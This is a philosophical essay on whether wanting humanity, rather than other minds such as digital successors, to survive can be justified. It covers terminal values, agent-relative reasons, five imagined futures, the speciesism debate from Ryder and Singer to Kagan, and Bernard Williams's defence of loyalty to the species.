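# Is It Justified to Want a Human Future? Terminal Values and the Preference for Humans over Other Minds

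## Terminal values, minds and five possible futures

A preference for a human future is the wish that human beings, and not just minds of some sort, go on existing. Most people who have this preference have never needed to defend it. From the 1970s, philosophers writing about animals challenged it by attacking speciesism, the practice of giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Later, the prospect of conscious machines led some people to say that such machines might do just as well as humans, or better, as humanity's successors.

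It isn't obvious what is bad about human extinction beyond the deaths. Billions of people will die however long humanity lasts, many of them painfully and too early. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) suggests that the key difference from extinction is that others will survive them, and then asks why that matters. Some philosophers point to all the good lives that people could still live. Others say that humanity itself is worth conserving. These answers can lead to different conclusions if the survivors need not be human, because other minds might live good lives after humanity is gone.

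### Wanting a thing for its own sake

A man whose sister has pneumonia wants to give her penicillin, and he wants her to live. English uses "want" for both, but Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, uses a similar case to distinguish them. The sister's life is a terminal value, which means the man wants it for its own sake. The penicillin has instrumental value, which means he wants it because it leads to something else he wants. If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her, because he would still want her to live.

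Yudkowsky also gives the point in numbers. Let the outcome "sister lives" have a utility of 1 and "sister dies" a utility of 0. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over every outcome O, of the utility of that outcome times its probability given the action:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Giving the drug scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. The man's terminal values are in U. Instrumental value depends on P, his beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes. Swapping the two probabilities would make withholding the drug the better action without changing U.

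A terminal value need not outweigh everything else. If saving his sister would destroy the Earth, the man would weep and withhold the drug, but he would still value her life for its own sake. A person can also want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else. *Intrinsic values*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page, gives the example of someone who wants to own a dog partly as a means to companionship. Someone might likewise want humans around for their own sake and also because, so far, only humans write novels.

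One way to tell whether we want something for its own sake or for the sake of something else is to keep asking why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* uses the example of helping people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, which is good because it pleases them, and so on until we reach something that "just is" good. We can ask the same questions about human survival. If we want humans to survive because they love each other, make music and find things out, then any creature that did these things equally well could take their place. If our answers stop at "because they are human", the preference is terminal. This test doesn't show whether such a preference can be justified, which is a harder question.

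### Who counts, and who has the reason

A being has moral status if its interests count morally in their own right. A dog, for example, has moral status if there is a reason to spare it pain for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. Mogensen reports that many require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some think consciousness is enough, even without such feelings. Others think preferences might be enough, even in a creature with no inner experience. On that view, a machine could have moral status without being conscious.

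Moral status does not account for every reason to protect someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of a parent, who has at least two reasons not to kill her own child. The child's moral status gives a reason to every moral agent, including intelligent Martians, and being the child's parent gives her a further reason that applies only to her. It may be worse for her to kill her own child than a stranger's, even though the two children have the same status. A stronger reason to protect someone therefore doesn't prove that they have higher moral status.

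Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it applies to everyone alike, and agent-relative if it depends on who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates this with a phone call that would make a friend happy. Perhaps the caller's reason is that the call will make someone happy, in which case a stranger's happiness would have done equally well. Or perhaps it matters that the person is the caller's friend. Thomas Nagel's test, from 1970, is to write out the general principle and see whether it has to mention the agent again:

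- Neutral: if an act will make someone happy, then any person p has a reason to do it.
- Relative: if an act will make p's friend happy, then p has a reason to do it.

A preference for humans can be neutral or relative. If it is neutral, everyone, including an alien or an AI, has a reason to help humans survive. If it is relative, each agent has a reason to help its own kind survive. Humans then have a reason to favour humans, aliens have a matching reason to favour aliens, and neither side is making a mistake.

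Where the preference for humans fits in moral theory depends on its form. Mogensen takes the good to be agent-neutral, meaning that it reflects nobody's particular perspective. A purely relative preference for humans therefore has no place in an agent-neutral axiology, or theory of which outcomes are better than others. The preference could still affect what a person ought to do, since Mogensen does not assume that the value of outcomes settles that.

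### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who defends a human future may be claiming any of these:

- Humans matter more from every point of view.
- Humans matter more to us.
- Humans may favour humans, within limits.
- Human survival is good in itself.

The claim that humans matter more from every point of view implies that a fair-minded alien would have to agree. Renaissance Christians had grounds for this claim because they believed that God had chosen a human being for the Incarnation. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams considers the idea dead or nearly so, and he thinks critics are wrong to attribute it to everyone who gives humans priority. He argues that giving humans priority may mean only that humans matter more to us, which is unsurprising because we are human. Critics will answer that this states a preference without justifying it.

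The claim about limits is about what is permitted. A mother may feed her own child first, but she may not kill the neighbour's child for a kidney. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes similar views, on which an animal's sentience is enough to rule out harming it directly, but human interests weigh more when the two conflict. Those views give human interests extra weight because humans are rational, autonomous and self-conscious. A machine might be all of these too, so anyone who wants to favour humans over such a machine needs another reason, perhaps kinship.

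To call human survival good in itself is to value humanity in the way we value great works of art and natural wonders. The philosopher Johann Frick took this view in 2017. In James Fanciullo's summary, Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that responding properly to this value involves being disposed to ensure that humanity survives. This doesn't imply that humans matter more than other creatures, just as a cathedral can be worth preserving without mattering more than the people inside it. The view also goes further than the claim that survival is good for humans. Health is good for a villain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, but one can accept that and still deny that his being healthy is a good thing.

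### The five futures

Five imagined futures serve as test cases, and later sections explain what each view implies about them. In the futures without humans, we assume that humanity died out without violence, for example because everyone freely stopped having children. Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that a process full of killing is bad, so including a massacre would obscure any judgement about the condition.

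In the empty future, machines may run factories and fly ships between stars, but there are no conscious minds to enjoy or suffer anything. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes one way this could happen, in which artificial minds that work for wages end up without consciousness because it does not help them earn. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (2025), imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches.

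In the successor future there are no humans, but minds of another kind flourish. They have projects and attachments, and jokes that no human would get. Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds could benefit far more than humans do from the same resources, partly because there could be so many of them.

The emulation future has no biological humans, only human minds copied onto computers. In Mogensen's version there are many billions of them, derived long ago from scans of *Homo sapiens*, each with a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. They quarrel and fall in love in simulated surroundings. Whether humanity has died out in this world depends on what "human" refers to.

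In the kept-humans future, people survive only because others have a use for their labour, bodies or genes, or find them interesting. Elon Musk has offered a cheerful version, reported by Fortune (2023), in which a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists are curious about fruit flies too, and the flies rarely fare well. A curious AI might keep people in tanks, or let half of them flourish and make the rest suffer as a control group. People could also stop being useful. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* that the horse population fell by upwards of 80 percent after peaking around 1910. Some of the remaining horses still had work, and others had owners who loved them. If an AI kept people because it loved them, and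 they lived well, that would be closer to a shared future than to this one.

In the shared future, humans and other minds both flourish. Human towns exist beside civilisations of much stranger minds, and neither side owns the other. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for this future, though they think humanity would have to steer towards it deliberately. It may not be a stable ideal for everyone who finds it attractive. If digital minds get more welfare from each unit of energy, a person who wants the greatest total welfare has a continuing reason to take energy away from the human towns.

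### Agreeing on the facts and still disagreeing

Two people who argue about gun control may both want less crime and disagree only about whether a ban would reduce it. Evidence could settle that dispute, but not one in which only one of them values freedom for its own sake. Arguments about humanity's successors mix both kinds of disagreement. People can disagree about whether the successors will be conscious, which is a very hard question of fact, and about whether it would matter that they are not human, which is a question of value.

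Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds in general, whatever those minds are made of. They call the killing of humanity a tragedy in its own right, but much of their case against replacement rests on the forecast that a superintelligence built in haste would probably leave galaxies with nobody in them. If they believed that the successors would flourish and that nobody would die, much of their objection would disappear.

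No such news would change Nina Panickssery's view. In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), she grants that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to random people with similar traits. This preference is almost purely agent-relative. She added, in reply to a reader, that it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs.

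Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) tries to isolate the value question by imagining an alien invasion. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams, and they plan to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. Alexander expects nearly everybody to side with the humans, and he is probably right. But people may do so because the aliens are murderers, not because they prefer their own species, so the case is weaker evidence of that preference than it first seems.

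An example without bloodshed works better. Suppose Ruth and Tomas agree on every fact about the five futures, including how well each life goes, on a scale where 0 is a life no better than no life at all. The figures are invented, and populations and totals are in billions. In the kept-humans future, the keepers are machines that feel nothing.

| Future | Who exists, and how well each life goes | Total welfare | Ruth's rank | Tomas's rank |
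|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nobody | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Successor | 1,000 digital minds at 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Emulation | 100 copied human minds at 8 | 800 | 3 | 4 |
| Kept-humans | 1 human at 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Shared | 10 humans at 8, 500 other minds at 10 | 5,080 | 2 | 1 |

Ruth ranks the futures by total welfare. Tomas ranks any future with living humans above any future without them, and then goes by total welfare. Both rank the empty future last, so they could campaign together against it for years before noticing that they disagree about the successors. No experiment would make their rankings agree.

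The table does not show which of two claims Tomas is making. He may think that human survival is good in itself, in which case an AI that read his list would have a reason to rank the futures the same way. Or he may prefer humans simply because they are his own kind, which would give the AI no such reason. His list also depends on whom he counts as human. If he counted the copied minds, the emulation future would move from fourth place to second.

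If the kept humans are instead slightly miserable, at −1 each, Ruth moves their future to the bottom, below the empty one. Tomas's rule still puts it second. Many people who started out on his side would object to that ranking, and would have to conclude that they had wanted humans to live well all along and had written the rule down badly.

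## The charge that favouring humans is a prejudice, 1970 to 2016

Many critics would call Tomas's ranking speciesist. Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist at the Warneford Hospital in Oxford, coined the word in 1970 and circulated it in a leaflet. *Science and Speciesism* (Hopster, 2022) quotes a 1971 essay in which Ryder compared discrimination by species with discrimination by race. He wrote that "race" and "species" are both vague terms that people use to sort living creatures largely by how they look. Most people had condoned racial discrimination two centuries earlier, but now they condemned it. Ryder thought that anyone who accepts that it is wrong to make innocent humans suffer on purpose should, by the same logic, accept that it is wrong to do this to innocent members of other species.

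This argument is too brief to trouble someone who favours humans for a better reason than their looks. Peter Singer, then an Australian graduate student in philosophy, contacted Ryder a few months after the leaflet appeared. He made a fuller argument in an essay, *All Animals Are Equal* (1974), and then in the book *Animal Liberation* (1975). He had invited Ryder to co-write the book, but Ryder declined.

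### Equal consideration of interests

Singer (2023) opens *Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe*, a Polish translation of part of his revised book, with a parody of feminism. In 1792, after Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, the philosopher Thomas Taylor replied anonymously with *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. Taylor suggested that if women have rights, then so do dogs, cats and horses, which he expected his readers to find absurd. One possible reply is that women can vote as sensibly as men can, while dogs cannot vote at all. Singer points out that small children cannot vote either, yet the basic principle of equality still covers them. He asks for equal consideration, which does not require equal treatment. Consideration for a child means teaching her to read, while for a pig it may mean only leaving it with other pigs, with enough food and room to roam.

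People differ in strength, intelligence, kindness and much else. If the case against racism depended on equal ability, a study that found racial differences in ability could undermine it. Singer therefore takes human equality to be a rule about how to treat people, which gives the same interest the same weight no matter who has it.

Two interests are equal, in the sense that matters here, if satisfying them would do equal good to those who have them. François Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (2022), gives the example of Hugh, a human who listens to Chopin, and Pete, a pig who gets exactly as much good out of wallowing in mud. A speciesist gives Hugh's interest more weight because Hugh is human. Jaquet sets out Singer's argument against this as follows:

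1. Like interests deserve equal consideration.
2. If they do, then a human's interest and an animal's equal interest deserve equal consideration.
3. So a human's interest and an animal's equal interest deserve equal consideration.

The comparison with racism and sexism is meant to support the first premise. Racists often have their facts wrong, but Singer thinks their main mistake is moral. Even if one group of people really were less intelligent on average, it would still be wrong to care less about their pain. Most readers will agree, and must then explain why lower intelligence should excuse caring less about a pig's pain. In Singer's view, racists, sexists and speciesists all break the same rule, each in favour of a different group.

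The principle applies to any being that can feel suffering or enjoyment. A mouse would suffer if a child kicked it along the road, but a stone would not. Singer counts equal pains equally, whether a person or a mouse feels them, but he does not conclude that all lives are equally valuable. He says that death may be a greater loss to a being that is aware of itself over time, so we may have reason to save a person before a mouse.

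### No capacity fits all humans and only humans

The natural reply is that we favour humans for what they can do. They reason, talk, plan ahead and hold each other responsible. Singer and others answer with the argument from species overlap, also known as the argument from marginal cases:

1. Someone names a mental capacity as the reason why human interests count for more.
2. If the capacity is a demanding one, such as moral reasoning, then some humans lack it, including newborn babies and people with very severe cognitive impairments.
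3. If it is so basic that practically every human has it, such as the capacity to feel pain, then many animals have it too.
4. Either way, the capacity does not separate all humans from all animals.
5. So anyone who still puts every human first must have some other reason.

Jeremy Bentham observed in 1789 that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. A baby will usually grow up, though, so the harder case is an adult whose lifelong impairment leaves her less able to reason than a chimpanzee.

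One can accept the argument and still hold that intelligence determines how serious a killing is. The philosopher Kevin Donaghy said that killing a normally intelligent human seemed to him far more serious than killing one with less intellectual capacity than an adult pig. Bonnie Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, replied that he should have compared the impaired human with the pig. If intelligence is what matters, killing that human must be less serious than killing the pig, and she doubted that even Donaghy believed this.

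Robert Nozick raised a different problem for the appeal to capacities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined visitors from another planet who, as children, pass through every stage of moral development that human psychologists have identified, and then through fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to us. They tell us that it is permissible to sacrifice us for their own well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities, and that they could not see this as children.

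Nozick distinguished three moral positions by when a being may be sacrificed for others. A being in the top position may never be sacrificed for anyone else's sake. One in the middle may be sacrificed, but only for beings above it, and one at the bottom may be sacrificed for its equals as well. Humans tend to put animals at the bottom and themselves at the top. But if we were in the middle and had never met a being above us, we would not notice the difference.

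If we justify using pigs by saying that our minds are so much better than theirs, we can't complain when the visitors say the same about us. That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks superior capacities entitle their owners to use everyone below them. The story doesn't show that pigs and people are equal, and Nozick didn't offer it as proof that the visitors would be right. He noted that a later stage of development can be a decline, as senility is. The story also leaves room for two defences of favouring humans. Perhaps any being with a certain minimum of reason and responsibility should be safe from such treatment, and humans meet that minimum. Or perhaps it is permissible for humans to put humans first even if they are no better than anyone else.

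### The early defences

Steinbock took the first of these routes. She agreed with Singer that any creature's suffering gives us a reason to prevent it, but not that sentience alone decides how much the suffering counts. She said Singer's principle implies that feeding starving children before starving dogs is like a Catholic charity feeding hungry Catholics first. She thought we would admire a charity that fed all children in the order they arrived, but not one that put children and dogs in the same queue. She took this reaction as a reason to look for a justification, not as proof, because moral feelings can be mistaken, as Huckleberry Finn's guilt about helping a slave to escape was.

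She found it in three capacities. Humans can be responsible for what they do. They can help someone just because they recognise that person's need as a reason to help, which is why we can hope to reason with a human who wrongs us but not with rats that bite our children. And they want to pursue purposes of their own, so slavery is an affront even to a well-treated slave, in a way it could not be to a horse. Singer had argued that we would reject a hierarchy of people based on intelligence. Steinbock replied that this does not rule out a minimum, much as a voting age can matter without older voters getting more votes. A minimum would also protect us from Nozick's visitors, unless there is a second, higher one that we don't meet.

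Steinbock admitted that humans who fall below the minimum are a problem for her view. She doubted that anyone would find a morally relevant difference that justified experimenting on a chimpanzee instead of on a human with less capacity for reasoning. We feel closer to the human, who depends on our care, and we think "that could be me". She allowed that her horror at such experiments on humans might not be a moral emotion at all. But she saw nothing wrong with special care for our own species. In her view, giving special care to members of one's own race is not racist unless it means giving others less than one owes them because of their race.

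Carl Cohen tried to protect impaired humans more directly in his 1986 defence of animal experiments in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He argued that rights belong to all members of a kind that can make moral judgements, including humans whose disabilities prevent them from making such judgements. Cohen accepted the label "speciesism" and called it "essential for right conduct", because people who ignore the differences between species will mistake their duties. Hopster objects that Singer does recognise those differences, since he allows that different species often have different interests.

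It also seems odd to judge an individual by its kind. In 1990 James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee who learns to read, talks well about science and applies to a university. It would be silly to refuse him because normal chimpanzees can't read. If we judge this chimpanzee by what he can do himself, we need a reason to judge an impaired human by what other humans can do. Cohen's defenders could say that everyone should get whichever standing is higher, their own or their kind's. This rule would protect all the right people, but it still needs some other justification.

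Cora Diamond, in "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978), thought the search for a capacity was a mistake. She was a vegetarian, but she complained that arguments like Singer's could not explain why we don't eat our dead. A man who has died in a car crash can't suffer, and his flesh might be good to eat. We refrain because our idea of a person includes not being something to eat, just as it includes having a name and a funeral, and not because we have compared his abilities with a cow's. We learn what a human being is partly by sitting at a table where we eat animals. For Diamond, "human being" is already more than a biological term when we start doing moral philosophy.

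This makes sense of how most of us treat severely impaired humans, whom we protect regardless of their abilities. It is less clear that it justifies this treatment, because slave-owning societies also had customs that taught children which people mattered. Diamond knew that customs could change, and she hoped people would come to see animals as fellow creatures. She thought this was a better reason not to eat them than an abstract principle about interests. But her account makes it hard to say in general which human customs are worth keeping.

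Nozick took the second route in 1983, when he reviewed a book by Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, for the *New York Times*. He suggested that simply being human might command special respect only from other humans. On this view, the members of any species may give each other more weight than a neutral observer would. If lions were moral agents, nobody could criticise them for putting other lions first. This preference is agent-relative. It doesn't depend on humans being superior to animals or having a particular capacity, so the species-overlap argument doesn't apply to it. Nozick's visitors could favour each other too, but we wouldn't have to agree that they matter more than we do.

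But a racist could say the same about the members of any race. Singer thinks "we are humans and they are not" is the same kind of excuse as the racist's. Nozick had no theory of why species should be different from race, and said only that nobody had spent much time trying to work one out because the question had not seemed pressing. Bernard Williams later defended loyalty to the species at greater length.

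### Kagan's challenge

According to Jaquet, most writers on animal ethics came to think that speciesism was wrong. Shelly Kagan began to doubt Singer's case while teaching a course that included his work. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), Kagan argued that speciesism need not be a prejudice even if it is mistaken, and that most people are not speciesists.

Kagan argues that whether a belief is a prejudice depends on how a person holds it. His test, which Samuel Director quotes in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* (2020), is whether you hold a view on evidence that you "wouldn't otherwise consider adequate". Racists make claims about the intelligence or character of other races on evidence that they would dismiss on any other subject. A speciesist might instead find it intuitively obvious that human pain matters more. If she also gives weight to her moral intuitions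 on other subjects, Kagan says, she isn't prejudiced, although she may be wrong. But a racist could rely on his intuitions just as consistently, and few of us would want to clear him of prejudice for that reason.

Director defends Kagan's conclusion differently. He lists 25 philosophers who he says have endorsed speciesism or something that entails it, and argues that at least some of them are as able, informed and sincere as their opponents. He concludes that their opponents can't reasonably call them prejudiced. But Director's definition of prejudice includes irrationality, disregard of evidence and bad intentions, and many people would also use the word for a bias that someone doesn't know they have. Aristotle's defence of slavery suggests that even very able philosophers can have such a bias.

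Singer replied that Kagan had misunderstood him. His complaint was that speciesists violate the principle of equal consideration, not that they have poor evidence. His case therefore depends on that principle, which Kagan also disputed. Suppose that two people are equally miserable in prison, one innocent and the other justly punished for a terrible crime. Many of us think that the innocent person's pain matters more. If it does, equal interests do not always deserve equal weight. Singer could say that "like interests" are those that are alike in every morally relevant way. But to apply the principle to Hugh and Pete, he would then have to assume that species is irrelevant, which is what he set out to prove.

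In reply, Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), defended the plain reading of the principle, on which interests are alike if they are equally important to those who have them. He said it can justify punishing the guilty, because punishment deters crime and so serves the interests of future victims. Jaquet points out that this misses Kagan's objection, which was about whether deserved pain matters less, not whether we may punish criminals. Jaquet adds that the principle conflicts with the nearly universal belief that parents should give extra weight to their own child's interests, though he suspects that evolution explains this belief and that it may be mistaken. Singer might weaken the principle to say only that equal interests matter equally from a neutral point of view, which would allow special duties to one's family. But that would also allow Nozick's suggestion, since humans could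 then have special duties to other humans.

Jaquet still thinks speciesism is wrong, and offers a different argument. We should not give someone's interests less weight because of a merely biological difference, such as skin colour or sex, and species is another such difference. He borrows an example from Rachels, who took it from a science-fiction story. A teacher from Mars has a different body but is psychologically just like a human, and his pupils on Earth treat him badly, which we think is wrong. The example of parents threatens this argument less, because raising the child seems to be what matters about being a parent. Someone with an adopted child and a biological child should not care less about the adopted one.

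Kagan uses the example of Superman to explain what people believe if they are not speciesists. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a Practical Ethics blog post about his lecture, reports his view that nobody thinks Superman matters less because he comes from another species. Superman is a person, in the sense of being self-conscious and at least minimally rational, and Kagan thinks most of us give persons higher moral status. To cover humans who are not persons, he adds those who cannot become persons but could have been. He calls the result modal personism. On this view, a man who suffered severe brain damage as a baby has higher status than a dog with the same abilities, because he could have been a person. Kagan said he was not confident that anyone could defend the view adequately.

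Jeff McMahan called Kagan's view the best defence yet of the moral significance of being human, but did not accept it. In *On 'Modal Personism'* (2016), he argues that each of us is essentially a being with the capacity for consciousness. If so, a baby born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness could never have been one of us. The same is true, he thinks, of most people with severe impairments that began before they were conscious. Kagan's view would then protect very few of the people it was meant to protect. McMahan admits that his theory of identity is controversial.

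His other objection does not depend on it. If it matters that someone could have been a person, it should matter at least as much that someone still could become one. But then a late foetus might count for more than a severely impaired adult, which most people would find hard to accept. And if scientists learned to give dogs a gene that slowly turned them into persons, those dogs would be potential persons too, and humans would no longer be special. David DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, doubts that what could have been matters here at all. We may regret a narrowly missed field goal more than a wild miss, but the team gets no points for either.

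Singer observed that judging beings by their kind was not new, since natural law philosophers already did so. Kagan's version is more precise, but the critics' examples suggest that "could have been a person" is not much easier to justify than "is human". Kagan's Superman example is more persuasive, and suggests that many people who say they value humans would give full moral status to a stranger from another planet if he were enough like them.

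### Equal consideration in the successor future

The successor future contains nonhuman minds that live well. Singer's principle gives their interests the same weight as equal human interests. Ryder (2023), in *Speciesism and Painism*, applies the same idea to machines, writing that a given amount of pain matters equally in a dog, a robot or a human. Most of the defences against Singer don't count against this conclusion. If the successors can take responsibility, treat each other fairly and resent being used, they meet all of Steinbock's conditions. Kagan would count them as persons, as he does Superman.

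It doesn't follow that we should be indifferent between a successor future and a human one. Equal consideration is a principle about how to weigh interests, not about whom to bring into existence. A couple who decide to have a baby instead of breeding dogs need not think that a dog's pain matters less. Ruth, who ranks futures by total welfare, also believes that it is better to create whoever will add the most welfare, but Singer's premises, as stated above, do not include that principle. Tomas can give full weight to the pain of every mind that exists and still hope that future generations will be human.

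Tomas's position would be harder to defend if the successors already existed. Suppose that keeping humanity going meant shutting down a billion happy digital minds, or making them miserable. If Tomas approved because they were not human, he would be giving their interests less weight because of what they are, which is what Singer objects to. His ranking as it stands commits him to doing it, because it puts any future with living humans above any future without them, however much it harms anyone else.

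Even a preference that concerns only who will exist could be a prejudice. Imagine a man who discounts the interests of nobody alive today and wants all non-white people to have long and happy lives, but hopes that everyone on Earth a thousand years from now will be white. Most of us would still call him a racist. Tomas hopes that the people of the far future will be human, and he needs to explain why his hope is different.

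## Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to the species, 2006 to 2018

Tomas could answer that he is loyal to humanity and that this is reason enough. Bernard Williams (1929–2003) wrote a well-known defence of that answer, *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. He was especially opposed to utilitarianism, the theory that what we ought to do depends on the overall balance of happiness over unhappiness.

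### Important to whom?

Williams begins with the old idea that human beings have some definite importance in the scheme of things. Some Renaissance writers held that humans were the most perfect creatures in existence. Luther thought them wretched and fallen, but he still believed that their fate was of great concern to God. A modern person who concludes from the size of the universe that humans hardly matter still assumes that they have a definite importance, but thinks it is small. Williams suspected Bertrand Russell of thinking this way and preferred the attitude of Frank Ramsey, who said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends.

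Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view, so there is no test of cosmic importance for humans to pass or fail. A firefighter who saves a person before a dog need only believe that people are more important to us, not that they are more important in an absolute sense.

This answers critics who accuse her of claiming too much. Others accuse her of claiming too little, arguing that "because she's human" is no better a reason than "because he's white".

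### "Because she's human"

According to Williams, few racists or sexists have thought that merely mentioning someone's race or sex was a reason to discriminate. At first they discriminated without explaining themselves, because nobody they listened to asked them to. When they had to explain, they said that black people or women were weaker in intellect or character. These claims were false, and people believed them because they helped to keep the system going. If the claims had been true, they would at least have had some bearing on who should get a job or a vote.

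People who favour humans, by contrast, say openly that they believe in human rights. If they hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking what those people are like. They could point out that only humans have literature and advanced technology, but Williams could not see what this had to do with whether humans may eat other animals. It would be relevant only if the flourishing of literature were simply better than the flourishing of whatever cows do, which again assumes a cosmic scale of importance. He also thought the variety of insects was as amazing as anything in evolution, but people who use insecticide do not first establish that humans are better than insects.

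Williams admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference. A critic could say the prejudice is so deep that we can't even think of excuses for it.

Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, replied to Williams at length in 2010. Christopher Grau quotes much of the reply in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) and defends Williams. Savulescu objects that the difference between racism and favouring humans is an accident of history. Racists could say "he's white" and leave it at that, and people who favour humans could offer bad excuses, such as that humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have mostly worked in practice, and that an accidental fact about us can still be a deep one. Grau seems right about what Williams meant. But a racist who stopped lying about intelligence and said he preferred white people would be no less racist,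 so the difference can't do much to justify favouring humans.

Williams draws another, more useful contrast between oppressed people, who eventually speak for themselves, and other animals, which never will. The only question we face about other animals is therefore how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about black people is already prejudiced, because they can argue with him and make demands of their own. The contrast holds only while no other creature on Earth can argue and make demands, so it would not excuse anyone for ignoring intelligent successors.

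### Persons instead of humans

Critics of speciesism usually say that something other than being human matters. Singer explains why killing a human is normally more serious than killing another animal by appealing to self-awareness, rationality, a moral sense and autonomy. These are the features of a person, and he would check each individual for them. Williams asks why these features should matter if being human does not. One answer is that we value them, but we value human beings too. Another is that the world is simply better for containing self-aware, rational creatures. Williams thinks this brings back the belief in cosmic importance and the comforting thought that the universe favours qualities most of us happen to have.

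Savulescu thinks that being a person is what matters, and says that his view needs no cosmic order. In the passages Grau quotes, he appeals to qualities that humans value and to the badness of pain, which he thinks gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. Williams denied that anyone could have a reason unconnected to what they care about or could come to care about. Grau points out that even if Savulescu is right that such reasons exist, there might also be a reason to care about humanity whether or not we do.

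Singer doesn't believe in a cosmic observer either. He likes the phrase "the point of view of the universe", but according to a 2010 essay in The New York Review of Books, he uses it as a metaphor for the human ability to care equally about the welfare of all sentient beings. He learned one way of doing this, which doesn't require a cosmic observer, from his teacher R. M. Hare. Before saying what someone ought to do, you imagine being each of the individuals affected and ask what you would want in their place.

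So Williams was too quick to suggest that his opponents must believe in cosmic importance. They can reply that they are human beings using a human ability, but that puts them in much the same position as him. Hare did not think that reason required anyone to make moral judgements at all, so a person who refuses to do the exercise makes no logical mistake.

The critics still have one advantage. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, so it is easy to see why a pig's pain should count for something. It is harder to explain to someone who doesn't already feel that being human counts why it should.

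### The observer who feels everything

Utilitarians often explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows everything and is unbiased. Williams considers a simple version, in which the observer is against suffering and takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thinks that taking on every pain that any creature is feeling, for even a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare. If we really felt it and let it guide our actions, he says, we would destroy the planet if we could, and then any other planet with as much suffering on it.

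Singer and Savulescu both reply that this applies only to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering and give no weight to happiness. If a planet contains 100 units of suffering and 300 units of happiness, a negative utilitarian counts only the 100 units of suffering that destroying it would prevent, while an ordinary utilitarian also counts the lost happiness and finds a net loss of 200. Singer, whom Grau quotes, says that only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who counted both suffering and happiness to want the planet destroyed.

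Grau thinks that Williams chose the simple version because his point applies to every version. Grau compares the point with the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would make everyone happy in the end if this required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says no. Similarly, an observer who felt all the world's pain might find no consolation in its pleasures. Grau admits that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one that already exists.

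Another problem with the argument is that if all that pain would drive the observer mad, we shouldn't trust his decision to destroy the planet. One can also be impartial without feeling everyone's pain. A hospital manager can give equal weight to every patient's pain when she plans the surgery list, and she would probably plan it worse if she felt that pain herself.

The argument better supports Williams's milder claim that nobody could stay sane while caring equally about all the suffering in the world. If so, it isn't a prejudice to care more about some of it. But this would excuse almost any partiality, since a person could also stay sane by caring mainly about her own town, or about dogs.

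Williams also asks whether the observer would want us to stop animals from hurting each other. Much of the suffering in nature comes from predators, and he thought there was something crazy about the idea that we should try to reduce it. In 2010 Jeff McMahan wrote in the *New York Times* that he was inclined to think we have reason to want all carnivorous species to become extinct. Grau uses this example to show how little the two sides have in common. Williams thinks a theory with this implication must be wrong, while McMahan is willing to accept the implication.

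### Two kinds of alien

Williams thought that films like *Independence Day*, in which aliens try to kill everyone, make the question too easy. *The Human Prejudice* presents two harder cases.

In one of Williams's cases, the aliens are kind but disgusting, with faces that seethe with what look like worms, and they want to live closely with us. We never get used to them, and they would also like to make the rest of the world more disgusting, peacefully. A philosopher might remind us that their kindness matters morally and their looks do not. Williams uses the case to show that humans and aliens could accept the same moral principles and still be unable to share a life. The best they could do might be to sign a non-aggression pact and live apart, and a shared future might have to work this way too.

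In the other case, the aliens are fairly good-looking, benevolent and reasonable. They have run peaceful societies much more successfully than we have, and they have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble. They therefore plan to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

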